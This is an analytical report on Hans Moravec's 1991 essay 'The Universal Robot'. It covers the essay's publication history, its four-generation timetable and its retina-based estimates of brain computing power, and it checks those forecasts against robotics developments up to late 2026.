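# Hans Moravec's "The Universal Robot" (1991) and its timetable for robot intelligence

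## The essay, its argument and its timetable

*The Universal Robot* (1991), by Hans Moravec, is a 4,700-word essay on the future of robots. It predicts a "universal robot", a mass-produced mobile robot with arms that people could program for almost any simple physical task, as they program a personal computer for almost any task with data. Moravec expected the first models between 2000 and 2010, with about the competence of a reptile, and three further generations a decade apart, ending with robots that reason like people by 2040. Two of those four decades are over and a third is more than half gone, so much of the forecast can now be checked.

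Moravec was a robot builder, born in Austria in 1948 and brought up in Canada. He earned his doctorate at Stanford University in 1980 with a television-equipped cart that steered itself around obstacles. *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's profile of him in *Wired* (October 1995), quotes his frank admission that after ten years' work the cart reached its destination three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet. He directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 1980 to 2005, according to his *Biography*. In October 1988 Harvard University Press published *Mind Children*, his book on machines that match and then surpass human intelligence. The 1991 essay reuses the book's estimate of the brain's computing power, and its last part takes the book's title.

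### Publication history

Gottfried Hattinger invited the essay for Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria, and it appeared in September 1991 in the festival's catalogue, *Out of Control*. The catalogue text has the same dates as Moravec's July typescript. Ars Electronica's summary called the ending a "horror scenario". Moravec would hardly have agreed, since he regarded the machines in the essay's last pages as humanity's children.

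Reprints followed quickly. Moravec's *Publications* lists the science fiction magazine *Analog* and the magazine *The World & I* in January 1992, a British collection and a journal later that year, and the Siemens company review in early 1993, which also ran the essay in German, French and Spanish. The essay reached a NASA symposium in March 1993. The title page of NASA's *Vision-21* (1993) places the symposium in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, and lists NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute as joint sponsors. NASA's catalogue entry, *Vision 21* (1993), gives the same dates but puts the meeting at Lewis itself, and lists Moravec and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge among the four keynote speakers. Moravec's NASA text has a few changes of wording and no new dates.

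The essay next appeared in *The World of 2044* in 1994. Moravec's own list and a library record for the book both support that date, although Carnegie Mellon's database lists this printing as Moravec (1998). In 1999, MIT Press included the essay in an anthology of Ars Electronica writings edited by Timothy Druckrey. Readers of the anthology could mistake "2000–2010" for a forecast made just before the decade began, but Moravec wrote the dates in July 1991.

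### Why start from the bottom

Moravec begins by arguing that human instincts about work formed over 100,000 years of hunting and gathering, and that farming and industry have never suited them, which is why people have long imagined a tireless artificial servant. Since the Second World War, two groups of researchers had tried to give such a servant a mind. Researchers in cybernetics copied small nervous systems in simple circuits and built turtle-like robots that found their way to a lighted recharging hutch. Researchers in artificial intelligence tried to reproduce rational thought on large computers, and by 1965 their programs were proving theorems, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers.

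In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Earlier reasoning programs had performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen. The robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely, performing well below the level of a six-month-old child. The gap remained twenty years later. Two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the actual pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

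Reasoning is easier for computers than the perception and movement that people find effortless, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec explains it by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and selection organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are poor at it by any absolute standard. They overlook their skill at perception and movement because all humans and most animals share it, and they overrated their reasoning because they had no competition until computers came along.

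He put rough numbers on this. The average computer of 1991 outdid people by a factor of a million at arithmetic, drew level with them in narrow fields such as chess, and fell short by a factor of a million in perception, movement and common sense. (The shortfall leans on his retina estimate, which rates the whole brain by scaling up from the computing needed to imitate the retina.)

This is a persuasive account of why researchers misjudged the problem, but a weaker guide to the remedy. Hundreds of millions of years of selection suggest that vision is hard to design, but they don't show whether the machines were too slow or their programmers lacked ideas. John McCarthy, Moravec's thesis adviser at Stanford, had made this point fifteen years before the essay. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas then current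 would yield human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought that existing computers might be enough if somebody programmed them well. He used to joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, as Moravec (2004) reports in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

Moravec's essay weighs three ways of getting the software for intelligent robots. Copying nervous systems directly was slow, because examining a working brain in detail is tedious. Reasoning programs had succeeded in their own area, but that area was about a millionth of the whole problem. They also had no common sense, so a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Programmers could not just add the facts of everyday life, because each new fact can interact with all the others and the combinations would swamp the computer. The third way was to work from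 the bottom up through robotics. Engineers would build machines that see and move, then add abilities a few at a time in roughly the order in which animals evolved them, with reasoning last. They could look to animal nervous systems for solutions. In *Robots That Rove* (1985), Moravec had already concluded from the history of life that intelligence "seems to follow from mobility".

Moravec explained most clearly in a later piece, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), why this route could do without an Einstein. Natural intelligence evolved in small steps through a chain of viable organisms, he wrote, and artificial intelligence could do the same. A robot is viable if people will pay for its work. The best robots of 1991 cost as much as houses and were used in only a few trades, such as spot welding and spray painting cars. A cheap general-purpose robot would be used much more widely, and once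 it sold in large numbers, a growing industry would develop its successors. Moravec expected computer power to keep rising a thousandfold every twenty years, which would make each step feasible.

The dates depend on a market as well as on computers. If the reptile-like robot does not sell, the industry that should build the mammal-like one never forms, whatever happens to the price of computing. That industry showed little sign of forming in the 1990s. In *Rise of the Robots* (December 1999), Moravec counted a "paltry" 10,000 commercial mobile robots at work worldwide, from companies that were struggling or defunct. He also wrote that the larger argument would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some animal or human skill after they had enough computer power to match the whole brain, but he saw no evidence of such a skill.

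### Four generations

The essay describes four stages of the universal robot, which it calls generations. Moravec gave each generation a decade, which this report calls its window, and put the dates in the headings.

| Heading in the essay | Window | Animal comparison | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dumb Robot | about 2000–2010 | Reptile | Gets about on flat and rough ground and on stairs, finds and handles most objects, follows a fixed program |
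| Learning | 2010–2020 | Small mammal | Adjusts its behaviour according to good and bad results |
| Imagery | 2020–2030 | Monkey | Rehearses a task in simulation before doing it |
| Reasoning | 2030–2040 | Human | Joins a reasoning program to the simulator |
| Mind Children | 2050+ | Beyond human | Could replace people in every essential task |

The timetable omits the 2040s, and Moravec does not explain the gap. He also does not say explicitly whether a generation should arrive at the start of its window or just before the window ends. For the dumb robot he seems to have meant the start, since he expected mass production to become possible "in about a decade" (around 2001), though he also wrote that the machine needed at least ten more years of development.

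### How the dates moved

The 1991 dates were a revision of earlier forecasts. In 1974 Moravec thought that a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could assemble enough computing power for human-level intelligence in about ten years. Toward the end of the decade he estimated that it would take another twenty years, using a supercomputer, if people would spend as much as the weapons laboratories did. In the mid-1980s, with neither kind of funding in sight, he calculated when an ordinary $10,000 machine would be powerful enough and arrived at 2020 or 2030. Within about a decade, his estimate had grown from ten years to about forty. But the early estimates assumed a crash effort that nobody funded, while the last assumed only that computer prices would keep falling.

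The timetable changed little for most of a decade after 1991. When Moravec talked to Platt in 1995, he replaced the 1991 date ranges with single dates, each the last year of its range. He expected universal robots around 2010, robots that could learn by 2020, robots with an internal model of the world by 2030, and by around 2040 no job that people could do better than robots. Universal robots had been about ten years away in 1991 and were now fifteen years away, although no published date had changed.

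The first and last dates in Moravec's 1999 schedule are the same as the essay's. In *Rise of the Robots*, written for *Scientific American*, he predicts robots with the intelligence of a lizard by 2010 and a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities by 2040. The learning and rehearsing robots come in between, in the same order as in the essay but without dates. (The article's subtitle gives 2050, which matches neither the text nor the essay.) In his book *Robot*, Moravec (1999) also puts human-level machines at 2040 and has them surpass people by 2050. *Scientific American* reissued the article in 2008–2009 with its old text, and its dates are sometimes mistaken for a forecast made then rather than in 1999.

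The first real delay in the timetable came in a talk in October 2000. Moravec (2000), in *Robots*, put universal robots "sometime after 2010" in the abstract and at 2020 on the slides. The slide for 2010 instead has a small robot vacuum cleaner that maps the home and empties its own dustbag. Another, undated version of *Robots* by Moravec adds a utility robot with the skills of a frog at 2015. He had not yet settled on the delay, however, because the article he finished that December still had the universal robot "perhaps by 2010". That sentence is almost word for word the one in *Scientific American*, so he may simply have carried it over. In 2003 he used it twice more, with 2020 in place of 2010, in a Britannica entry dated July (Moravec 2003, *robotics*) and in a computing journal article that autumn (Moravec 2003, *Robots, After All*).

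| Generation | Essay, July 1991 | *Scientific American*, December 1999 | Talk, October 2000 | Britannica, July 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumb robot | 2000–2010 | by 2010 | 2020 | around 2020 |
| Learning | 2010–2020 | no date | about 2030 | within a decade of the dumb robot |
| Imagery | 2020–2030 | no date | no date | by 2040 |
| Reasoning | 2030–2040 | by 2040 | by mid-century | before mid-century |

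By 2003, the robots that move, learn and rehearse were each expected ten years after their original windows closed. The reasoning robot had slipped by less than ten years, since "before mid-century" puts it somewhere in the 2040s. This slightly shortened the last step, from monkey to human, to under a decade. Moravec had always planned to cover that step by attaching reasoning programs that the rest of the AI industry would have perfected in the meantime, so a short interval was not absurd on his terms.

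Moravec's 2003 calculation put human-level robots earlier than his timetable did. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains as advanced as a guppy's perhaps 200 million years later. Self-contained robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that pace, they would match the remaining 350 million years of evolution in about 35 years, reaching the human level around 2038. In the Britannica entry, this calculation comes just before a timetable in which robots are only as clever as monkeys by 2040. The calculation also depends on the large assumption, which Moravec stated openly, that evolutionary time is a rough measure of engineering difficulty.

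### Three tests

Each of the essay's forecasts faces three tests.

The test for each prediction is whether it came true within the window Moravec gave in July 1991. The closing year of each window is the deadline, because Moravec himself came to read the windows that way. The dates he published in 2000 and 2003 show that he had changed his mind, but they do not extend the deadlines. The deadline is still four years away for the rehearsing robot and fourteen for the reasoning robot, so neither can be late yet, though either could already have arrived early.

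It matters whether the robot Moravec predicted for 2010 exists in December 2026, because a prediction that was ten years too early is a different sort of error from a prediction of a robot that nobody can buy today. The robot has to meet the essay's own standard, which is a mass-produced machine that does many jobs in factories and eventually in homes. A laboratory demonstration doesn't meet that standard, and neither does a product that does one job well.

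Moravec predicted that robots would develop perception and movement first and human-level reasoning last, driven by a robot industry that would grow by selling each generation. He expected the robot's mind to run on quite conventional computers, with programs built on statistics, geometry and other heavy numerical work. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many connections, appear in the essay only in a list of 1980s fads, alongside expert systems and fuzzy logic. He wrote that each had produced simple showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

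## How much computing power a robot would need

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec needed to know how fast a computer must run to do the work of a brain. He worked it out from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina better than any other large circuit in the nervous system, and robot builders had already written programs that do some of the same things. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the sum. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, each carrying signals about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. That gives:

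1 million patches × 10 detections a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion operations per second

In 1991 it took a leading supercomputer, the Cray 2, to run that fast.

The essay multiplies its figure for the retina by 10,000 to get ten trillion operations per second for the whole brain. In his 2004 note on how his forecasts had changed, Moravec explains that he had scaled up by neuron count. In the late 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so his estimate rose to 100 trillion.

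When computers double in speed every two years, a tenfold difference in the estimate shifts the timetable by less than seven years. Defensible ways of scaling from the retina to the whole brain differ by much more than that. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies several of them to Moravec's figure of a billion operations per second for the retina. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, the junctions between neurons. Depending on which ratio is used, the estimate for the brain ranges from one trillion to 1,000 trillion operations per second. At the rate of progress that Moravec reported for most of the century, computers would take twenty years to get from the lower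 figure to the higher one.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that different tissues are not comparable by volume and that the comparison should count neurons instead. He concluded that 100 trillion might be ten to a hundred times too low, but his own neuron counts make it too high by that much. Moravec defended the use of volume by arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one of twice the size, with the same energy and materials, so computation per cubic centimetre should stay roughly constant. He admitted that the retina could be more or less computationally dense than average brain tissue, and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with.

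Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. The special chips in Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running at three trillion operations per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and the comparison would also have fit a brain estimate ten times higher or lower.

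Carlsmith concluded that 1,000 trillion operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. That is ten times Moravec's later figure and a hundred times the essay's. Carlsmith gave more weight to a different method, which counts the signals passing between neurons and allows some computation for each. This method gives a range from ten trillion, the essay's figure, to 100,000 trillion.

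Carlsmith also finds Moravec's retina calculation incomplete, because it leaves out the retina's ability to anticipate motion, adapt to huge changes in light and suppress vision while the eye jumps. Recent neural network models of retinal cells would need at least ten trillion operations per second for the retina alone, 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, since the models predict the exact firing of each cell and may use far more computation than seeing requires.

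### Two growth rates in one essay

The essay's abstract expects computer power to grow a thousandfold "in the next decade". In the body of the essay, Moravec reports that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every *twenty* years for most of the century. The two rates lead to very different dates. The computers on desks and in robots in 1991 ran at about a million operations per second, and starting from there:

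| Milestone | Thousandfold every 20 years | Thousandfold every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in 2001 | 32 million | 1 billion |
| 1 billion (dumb robot) | 2011 | 2001 |
| 10 trillion (brain, 1991 estimate) | 2038 | 2014 |
| 100 trillion (brain, 1998 estimate) | 2044 | 2018 |
| 1,000 trillion (Carlsmith) | 2051 | 2021 |

Moravec used both rates of growth in computing power. The dumb robot needed a billion operations per second, so it could arrive early in the period he predicted only at the faster rate. For the reasoning robot he used the slower rate, and imagined that computers forty years on would be a million times as fast. The two rates conflict less than they seem to, because he expected this first, dumb robot to have perhaps ten processors, each running at 100 million operations per second. A single processor therefore had to become only a hundred times as fast in the decade, compared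 with 32 times at the slower rate.

The faster forecast came true. Robot computers stayed at about a million operations per second until around 1990 because the industry's progress went into making them smaller and cheaper, and their cost fell from millions of dollars to a few thousand. Prices then levelled off and speeds rose quickly. Expensive workstations reached 100 million operations per second by the middle of the 1990s. By 1999, Moravec wrote in *Scientific American*, high-end desktops were near a billion and a $1,600 Apple laptop managed more than half that. Working robots lagged behind, with the smartest commercial models of 1999 running at ten million. It was 2004 before Moravec could point to a company, Seegrid, that was building vehicles with about a billion on board.

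In 1998 Moravec wrongly thought this pace could last another three decades. Rahman measures the speed of AI processors in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, and that doubling time implies a thousandfold gain in about 23 years. Performance per dollar has grown faster recently. The research group Epoch AI finds that for AI chips it has risen 49% a year since 2023, a rate that would produce a thousandfold gain in about 17 years.

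### What the money bought

Comparing these machines with Moravec's figures depends on what counts as an operation. His examples were adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. The nearest modern equivalent is arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven digits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses 32-bit arithmetic to compare old and new chips, because many recent chips are much faster with shorter, less precise numbers.

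On the 32-bit measure, the essay's ten trillion calculations per second became affordable well before Moravec had expected. In *Mind Children* he had predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Virginia Tech passed it in 2004 with 1,100 linked Macintoshes, for about $6 million. He had expected a $10,000 machine in 2020 or 2030, but researchers at the University of Antwerp built one for €6,000 in late 2009, using a desktop computer with seven graphics cards. By November 2020, Microsoft's $499 Xbox Series X games console could do 12 trillion calculations per second. Virginia Tech measured its cluster's speed with a benchmark, but the Antwerp and Xbox figures are peak speeds. Graphics chips reach those only when they can do the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once, whereas Moravec took his figures from tests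 on ordinary programs.

The later target of 100 trillion has taken longer. Carlsmith notes that by 2020 a single processor costing about $10,000 could reach it, though only with 16-bit numbers. Whether $1,000 is enough depends on the precision. Epoch AI rates chips by multiplying their operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. By that measure, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 175 trillion 8-bit operations per second, equivalent to 44 trillion at 32 bits. If prices keep improving at the recent rate, the 32-bit figure will pass 100 trillion around the start of 2028. In his 2004 note, Moravec expected a $1,000 machine to reach the target by about 2030, which is close to this projection, although the Epoch figure covers only the chips and not the rest of the computer.

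Robots now carry computers of this class. In August 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA began selling Jetson Thor, an onboard computer for robots, and it lists the humanoid makers Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Figure among the first users. TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available* gives the price of the production model as $2,999. NVIDIA advertises 2,070 trillion operations per second, twenty times Moravec's higher estimate for the brain, but that figure has to be reduced considerably for a fair comparison.

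| How the operations are counted | Jetson Thor, trillion per second |
|---|---|
| 4-bit, crediting the chip for zeros it can skip | 2,070 |
| 4-bit, every operation performed | 1,035 |
| 8-bit, every operation performed | 517 |
| 32-bit | about 8 |

The top three rows come from *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025). The last is calculated from the chip's 2,560 cores, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle at up to 1.57 billion cycles a second. The choice makes a large difference in NVIDIA's own publicity. The company first announced the Thor family at 800 trillion 8-bit operations, and the figure rose to 2,070 trillion with the move to 4 bits, according to *NVIDIA Tells Resellers to Open Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Orders*.

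Depending on how operations are counted, the same $2,999 computer either falls just short of Moravec's 1991 estimate for the brain or reaches five times his 1998 estimate. The 8-bit count is fairer for vision, because detecting an edge mostly means multiplying and adding the brightness of neighbouring pixels, which cameras commonly record in 8 bits. The 8-bit count is a poor guide to software that constantly has to choose between different steps, because such software gains little from thousands of simple cores working in parallel.

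Memory is a tighter limit. Moravec argued in 1998 that a well-balanced computer has about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and estimated that the brain holds 100 trillion bytes. Thor has 128 billion bytes, about an eight-hundredth of that. By his ratio, this is enough memory for a machine running at 128 billion operations per second, close to the 100 billion he thought in 1999 would match a mouse.

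Thor performs eight trillion 32-bit operations a second, about 8,000 times as many as the billion-operation desktops of 1999, 26 years earlier. That works out to a thousandfold increase every twenty years, the essay's historical rate. Some of the progress is again going into lower prices and smaller size, as it did before 1990. The next two Thor models, which NVIDIA plans to release in early 2027, are slower than the current one, and the larger of them uses about half as much space and power.

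### Hardware without software

McCarthy told Moravec in 1976 that a computer as fast as a brain is no use without a program to run on it, and the commentators of 1998 raised the point again. Moravec had argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, using evidence from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. The economist Robin Hanson replied that many researchers had avoided those fields because they needed so much computing. These researchers had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect faster computers to supply it. He also asked whose computer set the pace, because if it was the typical researcher's, the field could progress faster by firing most of its members and buying supercomputers for the rest.

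Moravec answered with a small model in which computing halves in price every year and 1,000 researchers with ordinary machines reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million machines would have fast enough hardware by year 14, but they would have to make all the discoveries themselves, and he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error. Moravec thus conceded a good deal to Hanson, because the date would depend on how many people were trying things as well as on how fast their computers ran. He still held that, under the circumstances of the time, computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". His best evidence was that mobile robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were driving across the country a decade later.

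Later events count against Moravec. Desktops reached about a billion operations per second in 1999, on schedule, yet in 2000 he postponed the universal robot by ten years. He had raised the requirement for the first universal robot to five billion operations per second, so the hardware was not quite ready by his new standard, but at the growth rate he was reporting, that shortfall explains only two or three years of the delay.

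*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) generalizes the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how quickly they learn to build minds, and how much power a mind needs given what they have learned so far. Only the available computing power follows a steady trend, and not knowing either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast. In the essay's imaginary dialogue, the Moravec of 1988 predicts human-level AI for about 2010, when he expects supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations per second.

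Several readers objected that Moravec had not predicted this. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern noted that Moravec's 1998 paper predicts cheap hardware in the 2020s and treats it as something researchers need before the real work can start. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said the 2010 date was probably a misreading. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasts, noted that *Mind Children* predicts a personal computer with human-level power in forty years, around 2028, and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Moravec might have changed his argument between 1988 and 1998.

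The predictions for 2010 were right. Moravec did not expect anyone to use a supercomputer to imitate one person, so he waited for the price of computing power to fall. But he didn't always separate his forecast for the hardware from his forecast for machine intelligence. In one of his 1998 replies, he described himself as "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020", close to the date he was then giving for the hardware.

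Yudkowsky's main target was a newer forecast by Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague. She had used Carlsmith's work to estimate when people could afford to *train* a system as powerful as the brain, which takes far more computing than running one. In Carlsmith's example, training an image-recognition program took a billion times as much computation as classifying a single picture. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's 2020 report gave a 50% chance of "transformative" AI by 2052. Moravec predicted in 1998 that large computers at the factory would train the programs, which could then be copied into every robot, but he based his dates only on the computer inside the robot.

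In the 1991 essay, Moravec expects hardware to match the human brain in less than fifty years, or before 2041. He treats the source of the software as a separate question, as his defenders say. But the essay's headings place the reasoning robot between 2030 and 2040, and at the slower growth rate its hardware becomes available only around 2038. That leaves almost no time between the arrival of affordable hardware and the finished robot. Moravec allowed so little because he expected the makers of earlier generations of robots to have written most of the software by then. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies to the essay, even though his date doesn't. The objection is weaker now than it would have been in 1991, because computers capable of ten trillion operations per second became affordable decades before 2038, giving programmers that much longer to work with them.

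## The simple robot due by 2010 and the learning robot due by 2020

### What the first robot had to do

By 2010 a billion operations per second was cheap, so slow computers don't explain why the first deadline was missed. The rest of the specification was harder to meet. Moravec wanted a robot that could cross flat ground efficiently and rough ground and stairs safely, find nearby objects and handle most of them. It would probably roll on wheels, each on a controlled suspension with about a metre of travel, and climb stairs by lifting the wheels as needed. Hitachi had built a five-wheeled version in the 1980s. Moravec rejected legs, which cope better with difficult terrain, because they consumed too much power.

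The robot would have two or more arms, perhaps with hands like one at MIT that had three fingers with three joints each. A wide-angle sensor would track the surroundings, and a narrow one would measure the exact position of whatever the robot was about to pick up. Factories would buy the robot first, and households would buy it once the price had fallen.

The simple robot's programs would be fixed sequences of steps. Each job would need its own software and perhaps a special tool. If the robot banged its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef for Stroganoff, the owner would have to find it another place to work or "beg the software manufacturer for a fix".

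### The jobs on the list

Moravec named ten jobs for this robot. The table leaves out only the hooking of patterned rugs.

| Job | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Light assembly | Fixed arms in factories | Fixed arms, plus humanoids on some production lines |
| Cleaning bathrooms | Floors only | Floors, plus a few specialised machines for public toilets |
| Cooking gourmet meals | Laboratory demonstrations, such as pancakes | Machines for frying and other narrow kitchen tasks |
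| Car tune-ups | No product | No product |
| Weeding a lawn | Robot mowers, which cut weeds but don't remove them | Weeding machines, mainly for farms |
| Robot races | Driverless cars | Driverless cars and running humanoids |
| Earthmoving and stonework | Driverless trucks in mines | Some self-driving excavators |
| Investigating bomb threats | Remotely driven machines | Still mainly remotely driven machines |
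| Warehouse fetching | Carts and shelf-moving robots | The same, in far larger numbers |

Machines could do three of the nine jobs on their own in 2010: assembly, racing and moving warehouse stock. They already did two of these before the 1991 essay. In his 2003 Britannica entry, Moravec dates assembly by computer-controlled arms to 1978 and the first driverless cart to 1954, when it began pulling loads around a grocery warehouse in South Carolina.

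By 2010, American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan were using thousands of small tracked robots for bomb disposal, steering each one by remote control. Moravec left remote-controlled machines out of his count of service robots in 2003, so by his own rule these don't count as a success for his forecast.

Progress since then has been scattered. In 2023 researchers at ETH Zurich described an excavator that had built a 65-metre dry-stone wall, choosing and placing the boulders itself. This is very close to the essay's "detailed earthmoving and stonework". Farmers can buy machines that recognise weeds and burn them with lasers. The car tune-up is partly obsolete, because electronic ignition and electric motors removed much of the work.

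Moravec forecast robots that could do many different jobs. None of these machines can do another's job, but single-purpose machines have sold much better than seemed likely in 2003. By then, robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers had sold tens of thousands of units over several years. The most successful service robot was an office mail cart that followed an invisible painted track, with about 3,000 sold since the late 1970s. In 2025 manufacturers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots, most of them for household chores, and 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics. The 2025 figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, whose press release LiveNews.co.nz published as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

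Moravec expected this market to lead to the universal robot. In 2003 he predicted that robot vacuum cleaners would lead to cleaning robots with arms for dusting and picking things up, which would then lead to larger utility robots. The vacuum cleaners arrived, but the arms took much longer. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a vacuum cleaner with a folding arm that can lift about 300 grams, roughly the weight of a shoe.

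### Seegrid and other early attempts

Moravec tried to start the sequence himself. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, a Pittsburgh company whose vehicles use cameras to find their way around warehouses. Most driverless carts of the time followed wires in the floor or navigated by reflectors on the walls, which made them expensive to install. Seegrid's vehicles used a method Moravec had developed at Carnegie Mellon, in which the robot combines many unreliable measurements into a map of where things probably are.

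The vehicles had the computing power the essay specified, though by 2004 Moravec was comparing it to the brainpower of a guppy rather than a reptile. Seegrid went on to sell self-driving tow tractors and pallet trucks to factories and warehouses, so his navigation method worked commercially. But these vehicles have no hands, and most of the first universal robot's job was to find and handle objects.

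The PR2, which the Californian laboratory Willow Garage put on sale in 2010, came closest to the specification by the deadline. It had wheels, two arms, cameras and a laser scanner, and its computers were many times faster than a billion operations per second. Researchers programmed it to open doors, plug itself in and fetch beer from a refrigerator. Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at Berkeley had a PR2 fold towels, and it succeeded with all 50, taking an average of nearly 25 minutes each. The PR2 cost $400,000 and could not climb stairs. A robot of roughly the right kind therefore existed in 2010, but only as a laboratory instrument that cost as much as a house, which is how Moravec had described the best robots in 1991.

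Price was not the only obstacle. Rethink Robotics, founded by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, launched a two-armed factory robot called Baxter in 2012 for about $22,000. A worker could teach it a task by moving its arms. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says that the company delivered thousands of Baxters and a later model, Sawyer, between 2012 and 2018. Those sales did not sustain Rethink, which closed in 2018. Baxter was cheap and flexible enough to find buyers, but it was slow and imprecise, and a factory with one repetitive job could usually do better with a specialised arm. Rethink's failure is a serious problem for Moravec's timetable, which relied on sales of each generation to pay for the next.

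### General-purpose robots in late 2026

The current attempt is the humanoid, and its makers sell far more machines than Rethink did. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports shipments of more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) cites Counterpoint's count of over 16,000 for the third quarter, which brings the nine-month total to more than 38,000.

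Other counts differ widely. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, describe an industry report that puts shipments from China alone at more than 40,000 in the first half of the year. For 2025, the robotics federation counted about 7,000 humanoids, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counted 16,000. Different definitions probably explain much of that gap. The federation counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres that are intended for work beyond research and entertainment, and one of the best-selling models, the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, is about 130 centimetres tall.

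On any of these counts, humanoids are now in mass production, so one part of the 1991 forecast has come true late. Prices have fallen too. Unitree launched the G1 at $16,000 in 2024, and the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot, NEO, in October 2025. The largest maker, AgiBot of Shanghai, took in almost $300 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 9,700 humanoids in that period, so their average price was at most about $31,000.

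The uses of these humanoids are less impressive. The market research firm IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of deployments in 2025. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 still went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, whereas factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and public places.

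Some humanoids do useful work unaided. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. That month Agility Robotics reported that its robot Digit had moved 100,000 containers in a warehouse in Georgia. Both counts come from the makers, and in both cases a general-purpose machine repeated a single job, as a specialised machine would.

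People still do much of the work of humanoid robots remotely. The federation says that most applications of humanoids remain specialised and often need a human operator. When 1X opened orders for NEO, it said that a remote employee could guide the robot through chores it did not yet know. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that every company's current plan for robots in customers' homes involved remote operation, and that all in-person demonstrations of robots handling objects were remotely operated. Neither he nor the federation gives the share of working time during which operators control the robots.

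Brooks is a sceptic with a commercial interest. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now has a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots. Some items on his list of humanoids' failings are too sweeping. He wrote that they could not recharge themselves, but in July 2025 the Chinese maker UBTECH had already shown one changing its own battery. He also wrote that they had demonstrated no practical work, which is hard to believe if even part of Figure's account of the BMW plant is true.

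Brooks's judgement on homes carries more weight, because iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots in them. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written after July 2026, he says that nobody has yet shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He says the homes in humanoid demonstrations are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people.

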